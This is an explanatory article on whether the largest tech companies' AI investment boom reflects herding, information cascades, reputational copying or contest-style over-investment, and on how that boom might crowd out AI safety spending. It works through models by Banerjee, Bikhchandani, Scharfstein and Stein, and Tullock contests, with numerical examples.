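# Herding in corporate AI investment and its effect on safety spending

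## The AI investment boom and the question of safety money

The AI investment boom is the steep rise since about 2024 in large technology companies' spending on data centres, chips and power supply for artificial intelligence (AI). Most of the money comes from five American companies: Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Microsoft, Meta (Facebook's parent) and Oracle. Together they spent about $150 billion on long-lived assets in 2023, and they plan to spend roughly $800 billion in 2026. All five are building at once, which raises the suspicion that some are building because the others are, a behaviour economists call herding.

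The boom matters to AI safety, the effort to make AI systems less likely to cause serious harm, because both draw on the same companies, kinds of specialist and chips. A company that commits its cash to data centres may have less to spend on safety research. But the boom also enriches companies and donors who pay for safety work, and a crash could take that money away. Few researchers have measured any of this directly. There are good figures for investment but only patchy ones for safety budgets, and most of the evidence on how one affects the other comes from other industries.

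### Who pays whom

Capital expenditure, or capex, is money that a company spends on assets that last for years. In AI these are mainly data centres, the chips inside them and their power supply. *Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026), from the Bank for International Settlements, bases its estimates on a rule of thumb that the building makes up about a quarter of the cost of a new data centre and equipment the rest. The equipment ages much faster than the building. Alphabet gives its servers and networking gear useful lives of six years and its data centres seven to 40 years, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026).

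A hyperscaler is a company that runs very large data centres and rents out computing power. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Oracle do this, while Meta builds on a similar scale mostly for its own products. A frontier lab is a company, or a division of one, that develops the most capable AI models. OpenAI and Anthropic are standalone companies. Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs are divisions of Alphabet and Meta, and xAI belongs to the rocket company SpaceX.

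OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing power. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, tentatively estimates in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that they used perhaps 15% to 20% of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025. All five labs together probably used less than half. Much of the rest goes to tasks such as choosing which posts and advertisements people see.

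Broadly, investors and paying users fund the labs, and the labs pay hyperscalers for computing. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, triple what it spent in 2025. The hyperscalers put that income, profits from their older businesses and a growing amount of debt into new data centres and chips. A lab records its computing bill as a running cost, while the hyperscaler records the payment as revenue and its spending on the machines as capex. Adding OpenAI's $50 billion to the hyperscalers' capex therefore counts many machines twice.

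Customers and suppliers finance some AI companies' chips. Oracle (2026) reported in June that customers on its large AI contracts had paid in advance for chips or supplied their own, for a total of $75 billion. CoreWeave, a smaller company that rents out AI computing, gets some of its chips on credit from manufacturers, chiefly Nvidia. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, found that this credit grew 12.5-fold in 2025. When a supplier funds a customer who then spends the money on the supplier's products, the deal is called circular financing. Selling on credit is ordinary, but the worry is that it makes demand look more independent than it is and spreads one company's losses to its supplier.

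Until recently the big companies paid for data centres out of profits. Fitzgerald puts the combined free cash flow (the cash left after running costs and capex) of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta at $62 billion in the year to September 2026, down from $209 billion a year earlier. Amazon's fell from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion, as Chittum (2026) noted in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*. Oracle ended its financial year in May with free cash flow of minus $23.7 billion, having raised $43 billion in debt and $5 billion from shares. Aldasoro and colleagues had described this turn to borrowing in January, explaining that planned investment had outgrown the cash from the companies' operations. A company in that position has to consider which other spending it can cut.

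### How large the boom is

Wachter and Wachter compiled capex company by company from regulatory filings and management forecasts. The last column below updates their June forecast with the plans Fitzgerald collected at the end of October, plus an estimate for Oracle. Amounts are in billions of dollars.

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, June forecast | 2026, latest plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
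| Amazon | 64 | 53 | 83 | 132 | 200 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 31 | 32 | 53 | 91 | 180 | 195–205 |
| Microsoft | 24 | 28 | 44 | 65 | 175 | 170 |
| Meta | 31 | 28 | 39 | 72 | 135 | 135–145 |
| Oracle | 5 | 9 | 7 | 21 | 65 | about 74 |
| Total | 155 | 150 | 226 | 381 | 755 | about 800 |
| Share of US GDP | 0.6% | – | 0.8% | 1.2% | 2.4% | about 2.5% |

Oracle's spending for calendar 2026 has to be estimated because its financial year ends in May. The company spent $55.7 billion in the year to May 2026, The Next Web reported. It expects to spend $90–95 billion in the year to May 2027, with no more than $70 billion coming from its own net cash, according to 龙's *甲骨文电话会*, a Chinese account of its September earnings call. Adding half of the first year's spending to half of the forecast's midpoint gives about $74 billion.

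The share of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces in a year, is based on Wachter and Wachter's projection of about $31.5 trillion for 2026, which assumes 3% growth in current dollars. BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026), the official US release, reports that current-dollar GDP grew at an annual rate of 6.2% in that quarter, so the true share may be slightly lower.

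A bigger problem is that the companies report worldwide spending, while GDP here covers only the United States. The totals also include a lot of spending unrelated to AI. Of the $78.7 billion that Amazon spent in the third quarter of 2026, $51.1 billion went to its cloud division, and much of the rest went to things like warehouses. One crude correction is to subtract the $155 billion spent in 2022, treating it as the companies' normal spending. That leaves around $650 billion for 2026, or 2% of US GDP. This estimate is too high if ordinary investment has grown since 2022, and too low if some of the 2022 spending was already on AI.

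Microsoft's and Oracle's figures up to 2025 are for their financial years, but their 2026 figures are for the calendar year. Part of Microsoft's increase from $65 billion to $170 billion therefore comes from the switch to a later period. The table also understates total spending because it omits xAI and the smaller computing-rental firms, which Wachter and Wachter expect to add about $95 billion in 2026. Epoch AI put worldwide AI capex at close to $1 trillion a year.

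The share also doesn't measure how much the boom adds to American output. Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026) pointed out that much of the money buys imported equipment, so its net contribution to GDP is smaller. Aldasoro and colleagues use a narrower measure, counting only data centres and chip and computer factories on US soil, and get about 1% of GDP for mid-2025. The choice of measure greatly changes how the boom compares with earlier ones. On the five-company measure, investment in 2026 is far above the late-1990s telecom boom's peak of about 1.5% of GDP, but on the narrower one, the rise up to 2025 was half as large as the rise in computer and software investment during the dot-com years.

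None of this changes the upward trend in planned spending. At the start of 2026, the four largest spenders planned to spend a little over $640 billion, and by October their plans had risen to $720–740 billion. S&P Global (2026) noted that Alphabet's increase in July took its plan well past the $187.8 billion analysts had expected. Microsoft trimmed its plan by $5 billion in October, but this was because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity. The companies are already telling investors to expect higher spending in 2027.

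### Herding and what resembles it

All five companies have more than tripled their annual capex since 2023, or will have done so by the end of 2026. The table doesn't show why, because several motives would produce the same figures.

Herding means investing more than one's own information justifies because others are investing. A manager may take a rival's large budget as a hint that the rival knows something the manager doesn't. A manager may also copy peers for protection, because failing along with everyone else harms a career less than failing alone.

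Companies that react to the same good news can look like a herd without being one. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, told analysts in October that demand still exceeded supply. Oracle's management said in September that when chip rentals expired, customers were renewing or new ones were taking over at prices 20% above the old contracts, although most of the chips were at least four years old. If each company has its own customers waiting, each has reason to build regardless of what the others do.

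Labs may also match each other's investments because they are competing for the same prize. Suppose the lab with the best model ends up with most of the customers. A rival's new data centre then lowers every other lab's chance of winning, so matching it may be sensible even for a manager who thinks the rival has misread the market. Economists model this as a contest, in which every entrant pays its costs whether or not it wins. Contests can produce over-investment, meaning investment above the level that would maximise total benefit net of cost, even when no lab copies another's judgment.

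A thought experiment helps distinguish the motives. Suppose the public learned that Amazon had arrived at its $220 billion through a spreadsheet error, but would build the data centres regardless. If Microsoft had been building only to meet its own customers' orders, it would have no reason to change its plans. If it were racing Amazon, it would also keep building, because Amazon would still be adding the same capacity. But if Microsoft had been treating Amazon's budget as evidence that such spending was sound, or as cover for its own, it would want to cut back.

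Companies may act on their own estimates of what AI will produce, imitate each other and race their rivals all at once, and the mixture affects what anyone can infer from the boom. Wachter and Wachter infer AI's prospects from the level of investment. In their model, companies add capital until the expected return on the last dollar just covers its cost, so the surge projected through 2027 implies that productivity in the AI sector has jumped by a factor of roughly 2.7. This inference works only if the spending reflects the companies' own estimates. If a company is imitating another, its capital spending adds little information to the other's. If it is racing, some of the return it hopes for is business taken from a rival, which adds nothing to total output. Either way, 2.7 would probably be too high.

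### What counts as safety spending

Safety spending is the money, staff time and computing that go into making AI systems less likely to cause serious harm. It includes testing a model for dangerous abilities before release and developing ways to detect when a model is deceiving its users. Companies fund some of it by employing safety researchers. Foundations and wealthy donors support nonprofits and academics. Governments award research grants and run testing bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute.

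The boom affects safety funding from companies, donors and governments in different ways. Inside a company, a safety team competes with data centres for cash and with product teams for chips. A donor whose fortune is in AI shares grows richer as the boom goes on. A government's budget depends more on taxes and politics than on any company's capital spending.

Safety spending is far smaller than capex. It is also far harder to find, because no accounting rule requires companies to report it separately and partly because it is hard to define. Training a chatbot to refuse requests for bomb-making instructions, for example, reduces harm but also makes the product easier to sell. Anyone adding up safety spending has to decide whether to count such work, and that decision can change the total a lot.

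### Fewer dollars or a smaller fraction

Economists usually use "crowding out" to mean that one kind of spending displaces others across a whole economy. Baker (2026), in *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report*, argues that AI is doing this in the United States. Investment in structures other than data centres has been falling since the start of 2025, and businesses in several parts of the country cannot find construction workers. Baker thinks this direct competition for workers and equipment now matters more than higher interest rates. Similar competition could occur inside a lab, where a safety team with a generous salary budget may still wait months for chips, though this is conjecture.

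Other AI investment crowds out safety spending when it causes that spending to fall, either in level (fewer dollars) or in share (a smaller fraction of the total). The safety share is S/T, where S is safety spending and T is total spending on AI development within a stated boundary. If S grows at the rate g and T at the rate h, next year's share is this year's multiplied by (1 + g)/(1 + h), so the share falls whenever total spending grows faster than safety spending.

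If a hypothetical lab spends $20 million of its $1 billion budget on safety one year and $50 million of $5 billion the next, safety's share of the budget halves from 2% to 1%, even though safety spending is two and a half times as large. The five companies' capex is roughly doubling between 2025 and 2026. If total spending on AI development grows at that pace, safety budgets will have to double within a year to keep their share.

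Whether the level of safety spending or its share of AI investment matters more depends on the kind of safety work. A method for detecting deception might cost about the same to invent however many data centres exist, so the amount spent matters more for that kind of work. Checking a model's behaviour in use costs more as the model gains users and can do more things, so a shrinking share is a warning sign for this work even if the safety budget is at a record high.

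A fall in safety's budget or its share of spending counts as crowding out only if safety would have received more without the investment, and nobody can observe what it would have received. A safety budget can rise every year and still be smaller than it would otherwise have been, while its share can fall because a lab bought many chips, even if the safety team loses no money. The share also depends on which spending is counted. Dividing a lab's safety budget by its parent company's entire capital expenditure includes assets such as Amazon-style warehouses and makes almost any safety effort look negligible.

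### From investment to safety

The argument connecting herding to safety is that companies have reasons to invest together, and those reasons help determine how much they invest. That investment changes how much money, talent and computing remain for safety work. A bust (a sharp and lasting fall in AI investment and in the value of AI companies) would change those amounts again.

Company accounts measure the amount invested, with the flaws already described. The motives must be inferred from economic models and from how companies behave. For the effect on safety work, there are only scattered budget figures, and the best guide beyond those is what companies in other industries cut when cash ran short. What a bust would do to AI safety is conjecture, though the railway, telecom and dot-com crashes can help narrow the possibilities.

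The steps in this argument do not all depend on one another. Even if there is no herding and the companies are responding to real demand, safety teams could be just as short of money, because money spent on a data centre can't be spent on safety, whatever the motive. Alphabet alone had $924 billion of future purchase commitments at the end of September. Herding matters more for the risk of a bust, because companies that take their cue from one another may all stop investing at once, rather than each stopping for its own reasons as they would if they had relied on independent evidence.

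## Why rational firms copy one another's investments

Sensible managers across an industry can make a bad investment by treating one another's budgets as evidence that it is a good one. Under Bikhchandani and Sharma's (2001) test, an investor herds if she would have invested without knowing what others were doing, but holds back when she learns that they haven't invested. By the same test, a company herds if it builds only because it has seen others build.

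Firms can also overbuild together without copying one another, when each pays too little attention to its rivals.

### How an information cascade starts

*A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) gives the example of two neighbouring restaurants, A and B. Everyone starts out thinking there is a 51% chance that A is better. Each of 100 diners also has a private tip, and all the tips are equally reliable. Ninety-nine tips favour B, but the diner whose tip favours A chooses first and goes to A. The second diner can infer that tip from the first diner's choice. It cancels her own, so she falls back on the 51% and goes to A too. She would have gone there whatever her tip, so the third diner learns nothing from her choice and reasons just as she did. All 100 diners end up in A, although their tips taken together make it practically certain that B is better.

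The diners are in an information cascade, where each new decision-maker rationally ignores private information and copies earlier choices. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) works out how soon cascades start and how often they lead to the wrong choice. Its model is easy to restate in terms of data centres.

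Suppose a data centre costs $5 billion and will be worth either $10 billion or nothing, with equal chances. Its value will be the same for every firm. The firms decide one after another whether to build, and each sees what the earlier ones did but not why. Each has a private forecast that is right 70% of the time. A firm that is indifferent tosses a coin.

The first firm can rely only on its forecast. If the forecast is good, there is a 70% chance that the data centre is worth $10 billion, so on average it is worth $7 billion and the firm builds. If the forecast is bad, the firm doesn't build.

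If the first firm builds, the second firm knows that the first had a good forecast. If the second firm's own forecast is also good, it builds. If its own forecast is bad, the two forecasts cancel out, the chance of success is back to 50%, and the firm tosses a coin to decide whether to build.

Now suppose that the second firm builds too, and that the third has a bad forecast. Bayes' rule tells the third firm how to combine what it knows. It starts with even odds and multiplies them, for each piece of evidence, by how much likelier that evidence is if data centres are valuable than if they are worthless:

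- The first firm built, so its forecast was good. Good forecasts come up 70% of the time if data centres are valuable and 30% if they are worthless, a ratio of 0.7/0.3.
- The second firm built, so it had either a good forecast or a bad one and a lucky coin. The chance of that is 0.7 + 0.3 × ½ = 0.85 if data centres are valuable and 0.3 + 0.7 × ½ = 0.65 if they are worthless, a ratio of 0.85/0.65.
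- The third firm's own forecast is bad, a ratio of 0.3/0.7.

The first and last ratios cancel, leaving 0.85/0.65, or odds of about 1.3 to 1, which is a 57% chance of success. The data centre is worth $5.7 billion on average and costs $5 billion, so the third firm builds it despite its own forecast.

The third firm would have built whether its own forecast was good or bad, so the fourth learns nothing from watching it. The fourth firm is therefore in the same position as the third and builds as well, as does every firm after it.

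### How often the herd is wrong

Taking the firms two at a time gives the chance of a wrong cascade. If data centres really are valuable, the first two firms both build with probability 0.7 × 0.85 = 0.595 and both refuse with probability 0.3 × 0.65 = 0.195. In either case, every later firm does the same. In the remaining 21% of cases, one builds and the other doesn't. Their choices then reveal one good forecast and one bad one, which cancel out, so the third firm decides as if it were the first.

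A split therefore only postpones the outcome. In the long run the chance of the right cascade is 0.595/(0.595 + 0.195), about 75%, and the chance of the wrong one is about 25%. For forecasts that are right with probability p, the chance of a wrong cascade is

1 − p(1 + p) / (2(1 − p + p²)).

The model is symmetrical, so if data centres are worthless, there is a 25% chance that every later firm builds them anyway. Cascades also start quickly. If each firm's forecast is right 70% of the time, there is a 96% chance that a cascade has begun after four firms have decided.

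The table compares a cascade with a single firm that follows its own forecast without seeing other firms, and with five firms that share their forecasts and go with the majority.

| Accuracy of each forecast | Wrong when acting alone | Wrong cascade in the long run | Wrong when five firms pool forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 37% | 32% |
| 70% | 30% | 25% | 16% |
| 80% | 20% | 14% | 6% |
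| 90% | 10% | 6% | 1% |

Each firm copies because copying is slightly better than acting alone, but this leaves most of what the industry's members know unused. If 101 firms pooled forecasts that were each right 70% of the time, the majority would be wrong less than once in 10,000 times. In a cascade of 101 firms, the error rate is still 25%, because the hundredth firm to build adds no evidence to what the first two supplied. An outsider who sees a hundred firms building should be 75% confident that they are right, the same as after seeing two.

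Banerjee traces the waste to a side effect of each decision, which he calls the herd externality. A firm that follows its own forecast informs everyone after it but gets no reward for this. In his model, a large group can therefore gain if the first few members have to decide without seeing one another's choices. Each of those choices then reveals what that member knew, which everyone after them can use.

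Herding is worse when the first firm to invest is a respected leader. Bikhchandani and colleagues show that if the first firm's forecast is even slightly more reliable than the others', the second firm copies it immediately, and the whole industry then depends on a single forecast. They also think it plausible that the best-informed firm would move first, since it gains least by waiting to see what others do.

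Schaal and Taschereau-Dumouchel (2023), in *Herding through booms and busts*, put this kind of learning into a model of the whole economy. A new technology arrives, nobody knows how productive it is, and investors judge it partly by whether others are investing. When the technology is unproductive, herding can produce a boom and then a bust without any outside shock.

### Why a little news can end a cascade

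A cascade is based on so little information that a small amount of new information can break it. In the example, a firm with a bad forecast builds because it puts the chance of success at 57%. Suppose a public report then predicts weak demand for AI, and everyone knows such reports are right 60% of the time. The firm's estimate drops to 47%, and it decides not to build. A firm with a good forecast would still build, so each firm's decision now depends on its own forecast, and other firms can learn from that decision again.

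If the next two firms both have bad forecasts, they refuse. The firm after them will then refuse even with a good forecast, and the industry has moved into a cascade of refusals. This reversal eventually follows the bad report 62% of the time when data centres really are worthless and 11% of the time when they are valuable.

An unfavorable report will make firms with bad forecasts stop building if it has more than a 57% chance of being right. A single firm's forecast is more accurate than that, at 70%. The 57% threshold stays the same however many firms have joined the cascade. Bikhchandani and colleagues contrast this with conformity that comes from punishing dissenters or from the advantages of using what everyone else uses. Those kinds of conformity become harder to break as more people join.

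Widespread adoption can reverse quickly. In a New Mexico village, 84 growers could choose a hybrid corn that yielded three times as much as the old seed. None of them grew it in 1945 and 60% did in 1947, but by 1949 only 3% did, because the villagers had decided that it tasted worse.

Because cascades are fragile, wrong ones don't have to last. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated that when forecasts are right 75% of the time, the 1,000th decision-maker has an 81% chance of being in the correct cascade with no public news, 86% if one public signal arrives on average along the way, and 98% if ten do. The AI companies report results every quarter, so in this model a mistaken belief about current demand should not last long. Evidence on whether a data centre pays for itself over its whole life arrives much more slowly, and by then the company has already spent the money.

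### Why managers prefer to be wrong together

In reputational herding, managers copy one another to look competent, whereas in a cascade they are trying to make the best investment. *Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990) shows that a manager who worries about reputation in the labour market may mimic other managers and ignore substantive private information.

In their model, some managers are smart and others are not, and none of them know which they are. Smart managers get informative signals about an investment, while the others get noise that they can't tell from information. One manager decides first, and a second decides after seeing what the first did. The managers care only about employers' opinions of them, which employers revise after seeing both decisions and whether the investment paid off.

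Copying is attractive because smart managers tend to see the same things, even when those things are misleading. Employers therefore suspect that two managers who agree were both looking at real evidence, whereas if they disagree, at least one was probably looking at noise.

An illustration with simple numbers shows how strong this can be. Suppose half of all managers are smart, the investment has an even chance of success, and all smart managers receive one and the same signal, which is right 70% of the time. The others' signals are coin tosses. The first manager has invested. If employers assume that both managers followed their own signals, they will put the chance that the second one is smart at:

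| | Investment succeeds | Investment fails |
|---|---|---|
| Second manager also invested | 64% | 53% |
| Second manager stayed out | 20% | 47% |

A manager who joins a failed investment looks more likely to be smart than one who correctly stayed out. Suppose both managers invested and the project failed. If both are smart, the chance that they share a misleading good signal is 0.3. If only one is smart, the chance that both have good signals is 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, and this case counts twice because either manager could be the smart one. If neither is smart, the chance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The total is 0.85, of which the cases where the second manager is smart make up 0.3 + 0.15 = 0.45, so the probability that the second manager is smart is 53%. If the second manager had correctly stayed out, the two could not both be smart, because smart managers always agree in this example. Without that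 case, the probability that the second manager is smart falls to 47%.

A second manager with a bad signal will still invest. The two managers' signals cancel, so success and failure are equally likely, but investing leads to an expected reputation of 58%, compared with 33% for staying out. Employers will eventually realise that second managers invest whatever their signal, and will stop drawing conclusions from the decision to invest. Copying then leaves a manager's reputation at the original 50%, while staying out still reveals a bad signal and lowers it to 33%, so the copying continues.

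Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000) showed that this result requires smart managers to make correlated mistakes only in a special case, whereas Scharfstein and Stein had thought it always did. In that case, the investment has exactly an even chance of success. If smart managers' signals are independent, a second manager with a bad signal is then indifferent between copying and staying out, and correlation makes copying the better choice. But if the investment starts with, say, a 55% chance of success, the first manager's good signal and the second's bad one cancel, leaving the chance at 55%. A second manager who wants to be seen making the right call will then invest even without correlation.

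The owners may not want the manager to invest. Suppose success earns $1 and failure loses $1.50. At a 55% chance of success, the investment loses 12.5 cents on average, so owners who had seen both signals would turn it down. The manager accepts it because employers in the model judge managers on whether their forecasts were right and ignore how much money was at stake. This version of herding seems to me the most worrying for investments with a large downside, though real boards do notice the size of a loss.

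Reputation can also affect how investment ends. *Investment Busts, Reputation, and the Temptation to Blend in with the Crowd* (Grenadier, Malenko and Strebulaev, 2013) models managers who keep failing projects alive because abandoning one early would make them look bad. When a public shock forces a small fraction of projects to close, regardless of their managers' ability, many managers whose projects were unaffected close theirs too, because they can now blend in with the others. Managers who expect such a shock hold on even longer beforehand, so failing projects accumulate, and the eventual bust would be larger than the shock alone would cause.

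### How firms overlook their rivals' building

Shipping has a long record of booms in which owners order too many ships. *Waves in Ship Prices and Investment* (Greenwood and Hanson, 2015) studied dry bulk carriers, which move cargoes such as grain and coal, using data from 1976 to 2010. When ships were earning a lot, used ships sold for high prices and owners ordered many new ones. Those who bought at such times later earned low returns.

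Greenwood and Hanson attribute this to two mistakes. One is that owners overestimate how long unusually strong demand will last. Suppose a ship will sail for 20 years and normally earns $5 million a year, but a shortage lets it earn $15 million a year for the next two years. Ignoring interest, its lifetime earnings rise from $100 million to $120 million. A buyer who expects it to earn $15 million every year would count on $300 million.

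The other mistake is competition neglect, which means underestimating how much rivals will build. Suppose trade grows enough to employ ten more ships at a normal profit, and five owners each decide how many to order. If they all understood the situation, each would order two. But suppose each expects the other four to order only half as many ships as they really will. If q is the number each one orders, an owner keeps ordering until q + ½ × 4q = 10, which makes q about 3.3. Together they order nearly 17 ships when trade can profitably employ only ten more, and earnings collapse when the ships arrive.

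The two mistakes reinforce each other, because high earnings attract the new ships that bring earnings down. In an earlier version of the study, Greenwood and Hanson (2013) report that their model fits the data only when it includes both mistakes. This is better evidence than the herding models alone provide, since it comes from actual investments and their returns. But it covers only one industry, and Greenwood and Hanson inferred the mistakes from prices and orders instead of directly observing what owners believed.

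Competition neglect differs from herding and isn't fully rational. A firm in a cascade gives its rivals' decisions so much weight that it ignores its own information, while these shipowners gave their rivals' decisions too little weight. The remedies would also differ, since publishing every firm's orders should reduce competition neglect but would give firms in a cascade more decisions to copy.

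The shipping study makes good news about AI investment harder to interpret. Oracle's rising rents for old chips are evidence of real demand, but so were high freight rates, and poor returns followed them. AI companies almost certainly know one another's plans, since they announce them every quarter. They could still underestimate how much spending about $800 billion in a single year will affect the price of computing once all the new capacity is running.

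### What prices and experiments do to the theory

In the cascade example, a data centre costs $5 billion however many firms build one. Christopher Avery and Peter Zemsky pointed out in 1998 that this fixed cost matters a great deal, because prices in a financial market move as people trade.

Suppose an asset will be worth either $10 or nothing, forecasts are again 70% accurate, and the price always equals the asset's expected value given the trades so far. The price starts at $5. The first trader buys, which reveals a good forecast and raises the price to $7. A second trader with a bad forecast would value the asset at $5 and sell, while one with a good forecast would value it at about $8.45 and buy. No cascade starts, because every trader acts on private information and the price adjusts to reflect it.

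Romano's *Informational cascades in financial economics* reviews models in which herding can still occur despite flexible prices. In some, traders are uncertain about several things at once, such as whether there has been important news and how many other traders are well informed. The price then can't reflect everything that a run of purchases might mean, so traders may follow the run for a while.

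The costs of building data centres fall between the two cases. Orders from many companies push up the prices of chips, land and power, but nobody sets those prices equal to what a data centre is expected to earn. In the earlier example, the third firm would stop copying if the cost rose by more than about 13% after the first two orders, from $5 billion to above $5.7 billion. So rising costs could stop a weak cascade, but they probably wouldn't stop firms from investing if they shared a strong belief in AI.

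Share prices may spread mistakes as well as correct them. Dessaint, Foucault and colleagues found that companies adjust their investment in response to noise in their peers' share prices, meaning movements unrelated to the peers' real prospects. Managers seem to treat a rise in a peer's share price as information, and can't always tell when it is only noise. The effect was weaker where managers were better informed.

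Laboratory experiments let researchers see the kind of private information that companies don't disclose. *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2025) describes one that Marco Cipriani and Antonio Guarino published in 2009. Earlier experiments had mostly used students, but theirs had 32 financial professionals trade an asset in a version of Avery and Zemsky's market model. The professionals followed their private information in only 46% to 51% of decisions. In about 20%, they disregarded it and reacted to what others had done, by trading either with the crowd or against it.

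Professionals sometimes abandon their own information, but much less regularly than the people in a simple cascade. They also made plain errors, which no model of rational herding predicts. The experiment is better evidence about traders than about companies, since its participants were individuals making small, quick trades at prices that adjusted, whereas a board approving a data centre has months to think and a staff of analysts.

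### How well the models fit a few large companies

Each firm in the cascade model makes a single yes-or-no decision, but a hyperscaler decides how much to spend. Banerjee notes that herding is less likely when investors can vary the size of their investment, because the size reveals more of what they know. A company with doubts can plan to spend $150 billion when its rivals expected $200 billion, and the rivals will see the difference. He adds that investors often can't choose an exact amount in practice, since machines come in only a few sizes. A cascade may form more easily over whether to compete in AI at all than over next year's exact budget.

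The companies also keep learning from their own customers and revise their plans several times a year, while a firm in the model gets one forecast and makes one decision. Bikhchandani and colleagues show that a late decision-maker with better information can break a cascade, and a company with another year of sales data is in a similar position. Companies also inform their rivals when they explain their decisions to investors. When Microsoft trimmed its plan in October and blamed late suppliers, rivals had little reason to take the cut as a sign of weak demand. But a company has an interest in giving reassuring explanations, so its rivals may still give more weight to what it spends.

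These points count against a perfect cascade, in which learning stops completely, but they are consistent with weaker forms, in which companies give some weight to their own evidence and too much to one another's. *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, a later survey by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, treats a complete blockage of learning as only one possible result of watching others, along with inaccurate decisions and fragile mass behaviour.

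Cascades also do less harm when there are few companies. In Banerjee's model, two decision-makers who watch each other already do as well as they can, so the waste begins only with larger groups. Five firms that pooled forecasts that were each right 70% of the time would still be wrong 16% of the time, so a cascade that is wrong 25% of the time is worse, but not hugely. Reputational herding needs only two managers. It also fits a group of companies that investors and journalists constantly compare, although a founder who controls the votes has less to fear from the job market than a hired chief executive. So I find it a more plausible source of copying among the largest AI companies than a textbook cascade, but this is a judgement about which assumptions fit, and evidence on how the companies behave could overturn it.

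The assumption that fits AI investment worst is that what one firm builds has no effect on another's profits, because it usually does. Banerjee shows that an extra reward for being first to the right choice discourages copying, though herding can persist if the reward for coming later is nearly as large. Increasing returns, where a choice pays better as more firms make it, encourage copying and can lead everyone to choose the same thing. AI companies may face both effects, along with a contest in which a rival's spending lowers their own chance of winning.

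## Why competition for a few winning positions leads to over-investment

AI companies could together spend more than the business was worth to them even if each forecast demand correctly and none copied another, because part of each company's spending goes to winning customers who would otherwise have gone to a rival. Economists applied contest models to AI well before the boom. Naudé and Dimitri (2018), in *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence*, treated labs as contestants who all pay for their efforts, win or lose.

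### The arithmetic of a contest

In the standard version, n firms compete for a prize worth V. Firm i spends xᵢ and wins with probability xᵢ/Σx, its share of everyone's spending. Its expected profit is V·xᵢ/Σx − xᵢ, so it keeps spending until another dollar adds only a dollar to its expected winnings. If the industry spends X in total, the next dollar adds V(X − xᵢ)/X². Setting this equal to 1 for identical firms gives the amount each one spends:

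x = (n − 1)V/n².

When two firms compete for a prize of 100, each spends 25, for a total of 50. Neither can increase its expected profit by spending more or less. If its rival spends 25, a firm expects a profit of 25 if it also spends 25, 22.5 if it spends 15, and 23.3 if it spends 35.

Five firms competing for a prize of 100 spend 16 each, or 80 in all, and each expects a profit of 20 − 16 = 4. If all five cut their spending to 1, each would still have one chance in five of winning and would expect a profit of 19. As the number of firms, n, grows, total spending, (n − 1)V/n, approaches the prize's full value, V.

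Each firm in this example already knows the size of the prize, the number of rivals and what those rivals will spend, so sharing forecasts would not help. It would help firms stuck in an information cascade.

Several firms can also share the prize. *The theory of contests*, a survey of the field, includes a version in which the fraction is a firm's share of a joint output. A contest can also have several winning positions. Derek Clark and Christian Riis analyzed that case in 1996 by drawing the winners one after another, with odds proportional to spending and each winner dropping out of later draws. The table applies their method to five firms, with the total prize still 100 and split equally among the winning positions.

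| Winning positions | Value of each | Spending per firm | Total spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 16 | 80 |
| 2 | 50 | 13.5 | 67.5 |
| 3 | 33.3 | 10.4 | 52 |
| 4 | 25 | 6.4 | 32 |
| 5 | 20 | 0 | 0 |

Companies spend less when there are more winning positions, even though the total prize stays the same. Their spending therefore depends heavily on how many winners they expect. BIS's *Annual Economic Report 2026* (2026) suggests that a belief that only a few companies will win may partly drive the AI race. That belief could be mistaken. A little over a year after OpenAI released GPT-4, 16 labs had models that outscored the original version on a popular leaderboard.

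AI also departs from the formula because a losing firm can recover some of its money. SpaceX has rented spare computing capacity to Anthropic and Alphabet, its rivals in AI. Recovering money this way makes losing cheaper, so less of each dollar is wasted, but it also gives firms less reason to limit their spending.

How much contestants spend also depends on how they value money. Dickson et al. (2022), in *Rent dissipation in simple Tullock contests*, showed that if contestants value each extra dollar of winnings sufficiently less than the last, they may spend more than a small prize is worth but only a modest fraction of a large one. The basic example, in which five firms spend 80% of the prize's value, is therefore not a forecast for AI.

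### When spending makes the prize bigger

The basic formula treats all spending as competition for a fixed prize, but data centres produce something customers want, so a better example lets the prize grow.

Suppose five firms together invest $X billion in computing and customers pay them $20√X billion for it, so an investment of $100 billion brings in $200 billion. Each firm's share of the revenue equals its share of the capacity. If the five acted as one company, they would invest $100 billion and make a profit of $100 billion. If they compete, they invest $324 billion, bring in $360 billion and make a combined profit of only $36 billion.

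Firms over-invest because new capacity lowers the price that all of them can charge for computing, while the firm that adds it bears only its own share of the lost revenue. Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt described a similar problem in innovation, where a firm counts the profits it will gain but ignores the profits other firms will lose. A 2026 article in the Stanford Economic Review applied this "business-stealing effect" to the AI race and argued that it can produce too much innovation.

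Firms over-invest more when demand is less responsive to price, because extra capacity then brings in little new money and mostly moves revenue from one firm to another. In the example, a 1% price cut sells 2% more computing, and the firms invest 3.2 times as much as they would if they acted together. If the same price cut sold 4% more, they would invest about 2.6 times as much.

### Why firms commit early

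So far, all the firms have chosen their spending at the same time. If one of the five firms in the earlier example with a fixed prize of 100 can commit before the others, its best choice is to spend 43.75. The other four see this and cut their spending from 16 to about 11 each. The early firm now has a 50% chance of winning and expects a profit of 6.25 instead of 4, while each of the others expects only about 1.6. Total spending rises from 80 to 87.5.

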